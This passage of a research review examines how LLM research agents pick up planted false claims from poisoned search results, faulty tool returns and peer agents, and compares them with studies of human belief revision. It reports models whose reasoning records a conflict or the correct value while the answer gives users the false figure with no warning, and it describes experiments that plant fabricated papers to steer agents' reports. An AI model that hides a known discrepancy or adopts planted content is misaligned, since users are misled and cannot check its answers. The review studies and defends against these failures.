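| Draft | Most groups now use isotropic_field, which is more accurate than a fixed field | The figures, which a reader could have checked |
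| Report | Use the isotropic_field keyword | Any sign that the advice rests on one page |

Each rewrite is a fair summary of the text before it. The researchers made each document's search preview state or imply the false conclusion, so the agent may not have opened the page.

### When the claim arrives

In their July 2026 tests of DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with the same three models as before, Zhu and colleagues also varied when the false claim reached the agent. In one condition, the agent's first search returned the false documents. In another, later searches could return them if they matched the query. In the third, the researchers added up to three false documents to the end of the last list of search results, just before the agent wrote its report. These are the mean adoption rates:

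| Arrival of the false documents | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During the research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Late arrival raised adoption in both systems, and no combination of system and model adopted the late claim in fewer than 77% of reports.

An agent that retrieves a claim late has fewer chances to check it. The claim is also more recent when the agent writes, and recent text may have more influence. The experiment can't separate these explanations because moving the documents changes both. It also can't rule out that early claims drop out of the notes as other material accumulates, without the agent judging them false.

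Differences in delivery probably explain little of the gap. During the research, the documents had to match a query, so some runs may have missed them. To explain the whole gap, the documents would have had to reach only about half of those runs (44.2 / 85.5), but in the standard test they reached 91.5% of runs on average. Adoption was also low when the first search delivered them.

Two further experiments could separate the effect of recency from the effect of having a chance to check. To test recency alone, researchers could replay the same recorded search results, allow no further searches, and move only the false documents from the beginning to the end. To test checking, they could let the agent keep searching after the false documents arrive, then show it the false documents again just before it writes. The claim would be as recent as in the late condition, but the agent would have had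 time to check it. If adoption were still near 85%, the chance to check would matter little.

### How two research systems pass evidence on

DeerFlow follows a fairly direct sequence in which a planner divides up the task, a researcher searches with queries close to the original question, and a reporter writes from the documents the researcher kept. WebThinker breaks the task into narrower questions, compresses what it finds into a memory of documents, and drafts and edits the report section by section. Zhu and colleagues suggest that WebThinker's extra steps may weaken or discard misleading evidence before the final report.

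In their standard test, where WebThinker adopted fewer false conclusions than DeerFlow, they recorded whether any false document reached the agent. No agent adopted a planted conclusion without receiving one of its documents, so

adoption rate = share of tasks reached × adoption rate on those tasks

| Model | System | Tasks reached | Adoption when reached | Adoption overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
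| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

The two systems differed most with Intern-S1-Pro, but 17.3 of those 21 points arose because WebThinker's searches more often missed the false documents, and little of the gap came from how it handled evidence. With Qwen3.5-397B, the whole 10-point difference arose after the systems had retrieved the documents, as one would expect if compression helps, but a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.064). With DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the systems hardly differed. In the WebThinker runs with this model that the researchers inspected, the system reused false evidence from early searches when writing.

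The timing experiment is better evidence that WebThinker's extra steps have an effect. When both systems received the false documents in the first search, WebThinker adopted the claim about half as often as DeerFlow. When the documents arrived just before writing, its advantage disappeared. WebThinker therefore seems to drop many early claims before it starts writing. It may drop true ones at the same rate, though, which a test that tracks only false documents wouldn't detect. Planting true but equally obscure findings in the first search would show whether WebThinker drops false claims more often than true ones.

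### Noticing a conflict and reporting the false value anyway

An agent can also keep a false value after writing down that something is wrong with it. In their September 2026 study of faulty tools, Yang and colleagues found that most models called their tools more often when the returns were false, especially the code executor. The extra calls suggest that the models had noticed a problem. For more direct evidence, the researchers examined the reasoning before the final answer in runs that adopted a plausible false return. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether the reasoning mentioned a conflict or the correct value, and whether the answer warned the user. The two Qwen models with a reasoning mode make their full reasoning available:

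| Model | Tool | Adopting runs | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value | Warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Code executor | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Code executor | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |

In most of the code runs, the model had the correct number in its reasoning but gave the user a different one without mentioning the discrepancy.

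The figures for conflicts are probably somewhat high because the label includes remarks about rounding and formatting, which are likely in a task that asks for three decimal places. When three people labelled about 400 of the search runs, they agreed with 84% of the judge's "conflict" labels. A mention of the correct value is stronger evidence than a conflict label, although the model may have mentioned the value only to dismiss it.

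The table also leaves out every run in which the model rejected the false value. Qwen3-235B adopted the milder false numbers in only 19.2% of its code runs, and it may have noticed and discarded many of the rest. Noticing a conflict doesn't always prevent adoption, but these figures don't measure how often it does.

The Qwen models can't be compared with models from OpenAI and Google, whose interfaces show only summaries of the reasoning. The summaries for GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of adopting code runs, but a summary may leave out a doubt in the full reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only 3 of 214 adopting code runs had a readable summary.

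Warnings are easier to compare because they appear in the answer itself. Across all 14 models, both tools and every kind of false return, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false claim included a warning to the user (1,085 of 25,659). Muse-Glimmer-30B produced 727 of those warnings, all in search, where it included one in 53.3% of such answers. Excluding that model, the rate falls to 1.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included a warning about one time in ten, and most of the other models almost never did.

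An agent may have good reason to trust the code executor over its own arithmetic, but that doesn't explain why it doesn't mention that the two results differ. It can still report that its own calculation gave a different answer, and the user can then check.

### Taking back an answer

A model may also detect its mistake only after giving the answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often models take back a wrong answer without being asked. They used questions that models often get wrong, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, then had the model continue writing from each one.

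| Model | Took back wrong answers about people's birthplaces and jobs | Took back wrong answers about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When the models retracted an answer, that answer was wrong in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and question set.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's internal activations. On the models' own answers, the probe predicted which ones the model would take back better than it predicted which were wrong. The models seem to have treated most of their errors as correct while writing, although they gave the right facts when asked separately. When the researchers steered the activations towards "false", the models took back more than 70% of the answers in the test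 sets, which contained both correct and wrong answers. Steering towards "true" nearly eliminated retractions.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. On the first set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time without steering. When steered towards "false", it almost always continued, often adding details such as a birthplace that could expose the error. An agent that must return a short answer can't add such details.

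Yang and Jia tested small models without a reasoning mode. They left out reasoning models because those often retract their answers, so the reported rates probably underestimate how often current agents do so. The errors also came from the models themselves, not from a web page. This failure differs from the one in the Qwen code runs, where the model had already written down the conflict. Better internal judgement of truth might help a model that treats its error as true, but a model that identifies a conflict and leaves it out of its answer needs to change what it reports.

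### Is misleading a model easier than correcting it?

If a false claim changes a model's answer more easily than a true one does, later corrections won't undo all the damage. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. A model answered each question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The peers either all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were split, with three giving the right answer and three each giving a different wrong one.

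| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

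On average, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 points, while peers who unanimously gave the right answer raised the rate of helpful changes by 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They caution that the peers gave no reasons, which might matter more for correcting a model than for misleading it, and that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

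The baseline also exaggerates the contrast. Mixed peers already favour the right answer by three votes to one over any single wrong option. Unanimous right peers add three votes for the right answer, while unanimous wrong peers remove those three and add five for one wrong option. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed unanimous peers nearly every time, whether they were right or wrong. Yet its harmful changes rose by 91.4 points and its helpful ones by 42.6, because the mixed peers had already corrected more than half of its errors. Mistral-7B gained more from right peers than it lost to wrong ones. Without the baseline comparison, the gap is much smaller, with wrong peers succeeding in 62.9% of cases and right peers in 51.5%.

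A June 2026 study of debating agents by Becker and colleagues found the opposite pattern on some questions. Some of the three agents in a group read a passage about the question. On common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. On factual questions the gap was smaller, and for GLM-4.7-Flash it disappeared. An agent with a true passage has evidence to argue from, which the peers in the other study lacked. Whether agents are easier to mislead than to correct therefore seems to depend on the model and on what the correction contains.

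Individual agents were still hard to correct. In debates among five agents on the common-sense questions, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one. When the well-informed agents prevailed, it was mostly by outvoting the others.

### After the source falls silent

False claims can also last beyond a single answer if agents store them. In the simulated networks built by Yu and colleagues, each agent rewrites its private memory every round using the previous version, its neighbours' messages, its search results and its own conclusion. An agent that accepts the claim also publishes an article supporting it, which other agents can find in later searches.

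The researchers silenced the agent promoting the claim after the fifth round and let the others continue for five more. Acceptance rates hardly changed. Qwen3-8B accepted 95.5% of the most plausible claims both before the agent was silenced and at the end, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 73.3% both times. At other levels of plausibility, the rates changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Continuing to accept a claim after its source stops promoting it isn't irrational in itself, because the source hasn't withdrawn the claim or given any new reason to doubt it. The agents' mistake is in how they treat the evidence they have accumulated. By the end of the fifth round, five convinced agents could have published 25 supporting articles, all derived from one promoter. An agent that searches the shared web then finds what looks like wide agreement, some of which it may have written itself. Acceptance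 also stayed high when the convinced agents published nothing, so these extra articles aren't necessary for the claim to spread.

Yu and colleagues then tried correcting the claim from the sixth round onwards. The table compares this with leaving the agents alone after the promoter fell silent, and with a reminder to think independently that was in place from the start:

| Measure | Final acceptance | Claims that every agent accepted |
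|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The specific corrections worked much better than the general reminder. The correction sent to every agent may have worked best because no agent could miss it, whereas an agent saw a refuting article only if the article was among its three search results. More than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after receiving a correction.

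The agents had accepted claims about invented things on little evidence and may have accepted the correction just as readily, so the experiment doesn't show that they weighed it well. Sending them false corrections of true claims would show whether they can tell true corrections from false ones.

A web agent faces a further difficulty when a newspaper withdraws an article the agent has already read. If the agent's notes say only "isotropic_field: +17.3% accuracy" and the withdrawal notice names the article without repeating the claim, the agent can't tell that the notice applies to that claim. Recording the source beside each claim would make the connection possible and would also help the agent recognise when several articles come from one source.

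### Passing a claim on without endorsing it

An agent can pass on a false claim without adopting it. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes whether an article contains a complete false claim from whether it endorses that claim. An article that says "some reports place the briefing in another city" doesn't endorse the false location, but the next writer can still repeat that location. Under the definition of adoption used for final answers, such an article would count as a success.

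In Liu's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. Each writer received 12 items. Six always gave the false version and two the true one. From the third round, two more were either articles from the previous round or new outside material of the same length. In the last round, recirculating the models' own articles raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points.

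With two articles for each combination of 12 facts and four models, these differences amount to a net seven and eight articles out of 96. The result also varied between facts and models, so it illustrates the distinction better than it estimates the effect.

Liu next replaced only the false details in the recirculated articles with vaguer wording. In the 12 main cases, the writers reproduced the error about as often as before. This is not surprising, because six other items still contained the false version. An agent that removes a false claim from its own notes will similarly gain little if its next search returns the same false page.

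When agents discuss a question, the order in which they speak can determine whether the group adopts a false claim. Becker and colleagues found that the group adopted a single misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Part of this difference comes from the debate rules, because in one version the last speaker's answer becomes the group's answer. The misinformed agent had more influence than the others mainly because it disagreed more often. Agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to switch to its answer than to that of any other dissenter.

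### Checking before, after, or both

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, using the standard set of false papers. One was a paragraph added to the user's question that instructed the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified. The agent was told to support every claim that mattered to the conclusion with a primary source or with independent, reliable sources, and to qualify or omit any claim with weaker support.

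The other defence worked on the finished report. A second agent, running on the same model, picked out the important claims and searched for evidence on each. It kept the claims it found support for, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. These are the adoption rates for Intern-S1-Pro, which had the highest rate in every condition, and for whichever of the three models had the lowest:

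| Defence | Lowest rate | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37% | 57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Combining both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but for Intern-S1-Pro it did no better than either defence alone. Each defence alone cut Intern-S1-Pro's adoption rate by about a quarter, from 76% to 57% and 58%. If their effects were independent, using both would have cut the rate to about 43% (76 × 57/76 × 58/76). The observed rate was 62%, which suggests that the second defence often failed on the same reports as the first, or even reversed some of its effect.

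The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, including the false documents, so it could find the planted papers again and count them as support. The prompt has a similar weakness. It accepts independent reliable sources, and the planted papers look like such sources because they carry the names of different institutions.

Becker and colleagues also compared an early warning with a late check. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when all three agents had read a false passage and then voted. It did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. A verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the agents had stated their answers, never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions for two of the three models. The checking agent in the DeerFlow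 test also acted late, but it could search for new evidence and rewrite the report itself, which may be why it did better.

The DeerFlow results show only whether the planted conclusion survived. A checking agent that deleted both that conclusion and half of the true findings would have scored just as well, so a developer would need to measure how many true findings are lost before relying on either defence.

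## How agents compare with human belief revision

People also pick up false beliefs from what they read, and some findings about them resemble the results for agents. Distracted people find it harder to reject false statements, and a correction often leaves part of a false belief in place. Giving people and models the same false evidence is the most direct test of whether agents are gullible in the way people are.

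### People and models on the same questions

Shah and Ozgur ran a small comparison in which people answered 50 questions from one of their synthetic internets, with and without the false article. The people had no access to the real web. Their instructions, like the agents' prompt, warned that any source might be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 graded both the people's and the agents' answers.

The false article reduced human participants' accuracy from 98% to 93%, a relative drop of about 5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, a relative drop of 72%.

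The human and model results are only loosely comparable. GPT-5's figures cover 587 questions from all four internets. Shah and Ozgur don't state how many people took part or how long they spent on each question. The human figure of 93% is also slightly puzzling, because one answer to each of 50 questions can give 92% or 94% but not 93%. Perhaps more than one person answered some questions.

None of this is likely to explain a 75-point gap. With 50 independent answers, a score of 93% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%. Memory can't explain much of the gap either, although everyone saw each question twice. The order of the two conditions was balanced, so people saw the corrupted version first in about half of the cases. Even if memory had made every answer in the other half correct, people would still have scored 86% when they saw the false article first.

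The more serious limit is that these people knew they would be graded and had to cite the articles they used, so they probably searched more carefully than most people do. The 93% therefore reflects what attentive people can do with this search tool rather than the accuracy of ordinary web users.

Shah and Ozgur compare the agents' failures to human anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first, yet the people in their test hardly showed it. Shah and Ozgur also point out that people have a reason to stop searching early, because searching takes effort, whereas the agents could use up to 100 rounds without effort. Training might still have taught the agents to stop early, for instance by rewarding them for answering after reading the top result. Shah and Ozgur suggest this but don't test it.

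People do less well when they can only read the evidence. The fabricated evidence in the study by Wan and colleagues convinced both GPT-5 and most human experts, although the experts rated the evidence and GPT-5 rated the claims. Still, the two studies suggest that people and models may differ less in how they judge a single convincing page than in whether they then check it.

### Accepting first or judging first

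Psychologists have long disputed whether people can understand a claim without accepting it, a question that goes back to Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes held that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it, whereas Spinoza held that understanding an idea involves accepting it and that people can only reject it afterwards.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, explain the difference with a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has assessed. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until somebody reads and tags it.

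If both librarians have time to finish tagging, their shelves show equally well which books are fiction. When something interrupts them, the Cartesian doesn't know what an untagged book is, while the Spinozan takes it for non-fiction. If people work like the Spinozan, interrupting them should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not true ones for false.

### What happened when Gilbert interrupted people

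In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas tried to learn words that they believed were Hopi. A screen showed statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, usually followed shortly by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later, the students saw the statements again as questions and could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

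The second experiment used faces instead of sentences. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. This information came either before or after the face, and the interruption was a harder task in which the women had to classify a tone as high or low. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Experiment | What people had to remember | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
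|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | That a statement was true | 55% | 58% |
| Invented words | That a statement was false | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | That the happiness was real | 60% | 65% |
| Smiling faces | That the happiness was fake | 65% | 35% |

Spinoza's account predicts this pattern. In the word experiment, interruption also raised the share of false statements that students called true from 21% to 33%, while the share of true statements they called false fell from 22% to 17%. The rise just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the experiment included about 70 in total.

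A warning didn't seem to help in the face experiment. After an interruption, women made the same mistakes whether they learned that a smile was fake before or after seeing it. Gilbert and colleagues infer that people may be unable to choose a sceptical starting point. But the comparison includes only one interrupted fake smile in each order from each of the 18 women whose data they kept, which is too little to rule out a benefit.

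In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged sentences about it. They were more likely to call a false sentence true if they had earlier read it quickly without judging it.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, moved from memory tests to decisions. In two of their three experiments, people read about a criminal defendant and recommended a sentence. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), the reports printed true statements in black and false ones in red, and half the readers had a second task. The false statements made the robbery sound worse in one report, for example by giving the robber a gun, and less serious in the other.

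In an experiment described in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, people read about a crime and recommended a prison sentence. Some of them also had to look for the digit 5 among numbers that crawled past. These busy readers recommended 5.83 years when false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when false statements made it seem worse. Readers without the second task recommended 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 years when they made it seem worse.

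This result is more worrying than the one with invented words, because the false statements affected the prison sentence without anyone asking the readers whether the red text was true. However, readers busy with the digits may not have noticed or taken in that some of the text was red. A crime report is normally a list of things that happened, so a Cartesian reader who missed the colour would also have used the false statements.

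### Guessing and informative falsehoods

The percentages in the face experiment also fit a simpler explanation. After an interruption, the women called 65% of the real smiles and 65% of the fake ones "real", so they apparently didn't remember which were which and leaned towards "real" when guessing.

Suppose that a woman remembers the label of a face with probability m, whichever label it is, and otherwise guesses "real" with probability g. Then

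share correct for real smiles = m + (1 − m)g

share correct for fake smiles = m + (1 − m)(1 − g)

Adding the two gives 1 + m. Without interruption, m is 0.60 + 0.65 − 1, or 0.25. With interruption, it is 0.65 + 0.35 − 1, or 0. In this model, the interruption destroys memory for both labels equally, as Descartes's account would predict. The drop appears only for fake smiles because guessing "real" is correct for the real ones.

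The model fits only if g rises from about 47% to 65% when the women are interrupted. A Spinozan can reply that this rise reflects the initial acceptance. Four percentages aren't enough to settle this, so the dispute depends on why people lean towards "true" once they have lost the label.

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection and included statements in the word experiment that the students had never seen. When students wrongly thought they remembered one of these, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they had no general habit of guessing "true". But a statement they had never seen isn't quite the same as one they remember seeing but can't label.

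Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder separated memory for the label from guessing more carefully in two papers, *Spinoza's error* (2013) and *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (2019), and their results favour Descartes's view. The 2019 paper reports that load made people worse at remembering that a statement was true. This shouldn't happen on Gilbert's account, because a true statement has no tag for load to disrupt.

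Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, found a different problem, which is that some statements tell people very little when they are false. A student who learns that a twyrin isn't a doctor has learned almost nothing, since the word could mean anything else. The student can only remember the statement with a "false" tag, which can be lost. But learning that someone doesn't own a television is informative, because most people own one. A person can remember this as a fact about somebody unusual, without needing a tag.

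Hasson and colleagues showed 20 Princeton students faces paired with 48 statements. Learning that a statement was false told students something useful about the person in some cases, but little in others, such as "this person walks barefoot to work". An interruption made students worse at remembering that a statement was false only for the second kind. Nearly all of Gilbert's statements about invented words were of that kind.

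Their next experiment tested whether people believe a statement before they are told if it is true. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", which were labelled true, labelled false or left unlabelled. They then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. If people accept a statement as soon as they understand it, an unlabelled statement should speed up the response as much as one labelled true. But the students took 698 milliseconds after unlabelled statements, compared with 626 after true ones and 721 after false ones. A sample of 16 isn't decisive, but this experiment measures belief closer to the moment of understanding than a memory quiz several minutes later does.

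Gilbert's participants also had no relevant knowledge to check the claims against. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann tested people who did in *You don’t have to believe*. These people rejected false statements quickly and efficiently even under cognitive load, according to Ding and Ge's *Are People Easily Duped by Disinformation?* (2023). The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* gives the example "soft soap is edible", which people recognise as false even when distracted.

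The form of the question also affects people's judgments. Ding and Ge cite work by Street and Richardson in which people leaned towards "true" when they had to choose between true and false, but not when they could also say they were unsure.

The initial acceptance that Gilbert describes therefore seems to be at most a fallback for claims that a person can neither check nor connect to anything. Some researchers still think that people have a broader truth bias. *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) discusses the proposal that this bias comes from a general insensitivity to the quality of information, which would not require people to believe a claim before evaluating it.

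### Does more thought help?

Spinoza's account implies that people believe falsehoods because they don't think enough. An opposing theory, Hugo Mercier's open vigilance, holds that people start out cautious and need a reason to accept something new. The theory therefore predicts that extra thought will increase belief, because people mostly use it to look for such reasons.

Ding and Ge tested this in China in 2021 with 370 people, who rated four news items from 1 (very incredible) to 6 (very credible). One group rated each item at once. Another first answered further questions about it, such as how important the information was, and a third read it aloud. These are the mean ratings:

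| News item | Rated at once | After further questions | After reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: where Beijing Time comes from | 4.18 | 4.98 | 4.81 |
| True: photographs that reveal fingerprints | 3.78 | 4.55 | 4.46 |
| False: pupils walking home in a blizzard | 3.65 | 4.08 | 4.25 |
| False: deaths from rural cooking | 2.64 | 3.71 | 3.30 |

The further questions raised belief in true and false items by about the same amount, nearly 0.8 points, so thinking more about the news did not make people better at telling true from false.

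This is some evidence against the idea that people are credulous until they reflect. But asking people how important a story is doesn't prompt them to check it, and may suggest that the story is true. What people think about probably matters more than how much they think. The same may be true of models. Step-by-step reasoning made two small models more likely to accept the rumours that Hu and colleagues had assembled from true posts, while checking the link between the posts and the claim improved decisions.

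### After a retraction

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep using a claim after learning that it was false. In the classic demonstration, a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many people still relied on the paint and gas cylinders in their answers to questions about the fire. They did so less if the reports gave another explanation, such as arson.

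The alternative explanation may help because the correction alone removes the paint and gas from the story and leaves the warehouse fire unexplained. According to *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), people who meet an inconsistency first look for an explanation, and may then change more of their beliefs than logic requires. In the paper's example, Alice thinks that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie is worried. When Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well, she wants to know why before she changes her mind. If Bob adds that Charlie has a way of coping with worry, she can give up her general rule as well as her belief about Charlie.

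Some false beliefs are harder to correct because people worked them out for themselves. Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting* describes a 2015 study by Rich and Zaragoza, which found that misinformation is harder to correct when a news report implies it than when the report states it outright. Correcting the report may not be enough, because the report never stated the false conclusion.

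A 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't fully remove it, as summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). How well corrections work depends on factors such as their timing, the credibility of their source, and whether they fit the audience's worldview.

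Corrections also rarely strengthen the false belief. Early work by Nyhan and Reifler suggested that a correction could backfire in this way among people whose politics favoured the belief. Wood and Porter later looked for this effect in thousands of people across dozens of polarised issues, and found that corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts.

Backfire may be more common when people are discussing opinions than when someone is correcting a fact. Wise and colleagues had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with chatbots based on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbots gave the same accurate information but framed it differently. More than half of the liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for higher spending, and some people ended up more committed to their original view. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and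 Group-Based Processes*, describe a similar result in an experiment where 1,652 people followed a Twitter account that posted opposing political views. Six weeks later, the conservatives had become more conservative. Both studies concern opinions, so they aren't evidence that correcting a factual error, such as the wrong name for a museum's director, could backfire.

### Do agents accept a claim before judging it?

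On Spinoza's account, a claim is accepted first, and rejecting it takes further work. Agents' behavior often fits this account. When they had no answer of their own, even the better models tested by Yang and colleagues adopted most of the plausible false claims they retrieved. But an agent that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule would often do the same, since a plausible page is usually right. Adoption rates don't show whether acceptance came first, because they record only the final answer.

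In most language models, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the text before it. If a page says that Ines Carver is the director and then says this is false, the denial can't change the activations the model has already computed for the claim. It can only affect what the model computes from then on.

A model processes a claim before any verdict on it arrives. This order seems to fit Spinoza's view, in which people accept a claim as true when they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. But it also fits Descartes's view, in which people understand a claim before they accept or reject it, because the order doesn't show that the model marks the claim as true in the meantime. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check whether the activations for a claim before any verdict arrives resemble those for claims labelled true. This would be the counterpart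 of the word-recognition test by Hasson and colleagues.

A denial that comes before a claim can affect how the model processes the claim. A label before the claim might therefore help a model more than one after it. Researchers could test this with Gilbert's face design, using enough written claims to detect a modest difference.

### Is load in a model like an interruption?

The tone in Gilbert's experiment takes away time that a person might have used to reject the claim. A few irrelevant words don't have this effect on a model, because it isn't working under a time limit. A closer equivalent would be to limit how much the model can write to itself between reading a claim and answering.

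Turning off a model's reasoning mode does roughly this. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B adopted more of the plausible false search answers, which looks like Gilbert's result. But on document summaries, it gave up a slightly smaller share of its correct answers without reasoning. The two modes may differ in training as well as in the extra text.

Gilbert's result is distinctive because interruption affected false statements but not true ones. An experiment on models would need to measure both, because a model that accepted more true claims as well as more false ones might only have become more inclined to answer "true", as the women in the face experiment may have done.

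The clearest experiment on cognitive load in models doesn't fit Gilbert's pattern very well. On Gilbert's account, busy readers should have trouble only with rejecting falsehoods. When Emura and Sugawara added sums to the models' task, the models fell back on the more plausible reading of a sentence, which would also make a reader reject some truths that sound odd.

### Source cues without a side to take

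People judge sources partly by what they already believe. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro review studies in which people rated the methods of scientific research as better when they agreed with its conclusions. One explanation they describe is that people protect beliefs that matter to their identity, such as their politics. The other is that people care about accuracy but are too overloaded to attend to it, so a reminder can help.

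GPT-4's preference for its remembered answer resembles the effect of existing beliefs in people, although a model has no party or profession to defend. Training may still give a model leanings, so researchers can't assume that it judges sources neutrally.

Credibility labels can have a limited effect on people and agents for different reasons. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro cite an experiment in which people chose articles marked as sharing their politics even when labels indicated how credible the articles were. Reliability labels also had only a modest effect on the agents that Yang and colleagues tested. The people had more credible articles to choose from but preferred congenial ones, whereas the agents often had no truthful result to choose. More prominent labels might help the people, but they wouldn't add a truthful result to the agents' options.

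An agent's response to format is harder to explain by motives. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the same false claim was much more persuasive as a paper than as a social post. People may also trust a paper more than a post, but they can draw on their experience with particular journals and on the opinions of friends and colleagues, while the agents had only an invented name and a style of writing to judge by.

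### Correction when the text is still there

In Yu and colleagues' simulated networks, some agents still accepted a false claim after receiving a correction. This looks similar to how people keep part of a belief after it has been corrected.

The two studies measure different things, though. Yu and colleagues counted agents that still accepted the claim, while the warehouse experiment tested whether people used the claim in their reasoning, which they can do even when they know there was no paint in the closet. A matching test for an agent would have to ask about something that depends on the claim. For example, after correcting the page about Carver, a researcher could ask the agent whom to write to about borrowing a painting from the museum. An agent that reported the correction accurately but still said to write to Carver would show something close to continued influence.

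The same test could show whether explanations help agents as they help people. One correction would state only that Carver isn't the director. Another would add that she runs the exhibitions and that a reporter confused the two posts. An agent needs the explanation less if the museum's announcement already names Okoro, because it then knows who the director is. The test should therefore include a version in which the agent never learns this.

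Even if people and agents gave identical answers, the cause might differ. A person in the warehouse experiment has to remember the correction when answering. Psychologists distinguish familiarity, a quick sense of having met something before, from recollection, the slower retrieval of details such as where it came from and whether it was true. A person may find the paint familiar without recalling the correction.

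An agent with both the original report and the correction in its context doesn't depend on recollection as a person does, because it can draw on the exact text of both at every step. If it still uses the retracted claim, it has given the wrong text more weight or hasn't connected the two, and a longer memory wouldn't help. Some of the agents in *DRNOISE* failed this way, even though their context already contained a record that refuted the false summary.

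A fair comparison would therefore give people and agents the same access to the text:

| What is available when the question comes | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the correction in full | Both reports stay on the desk | Both reports stay in the context |
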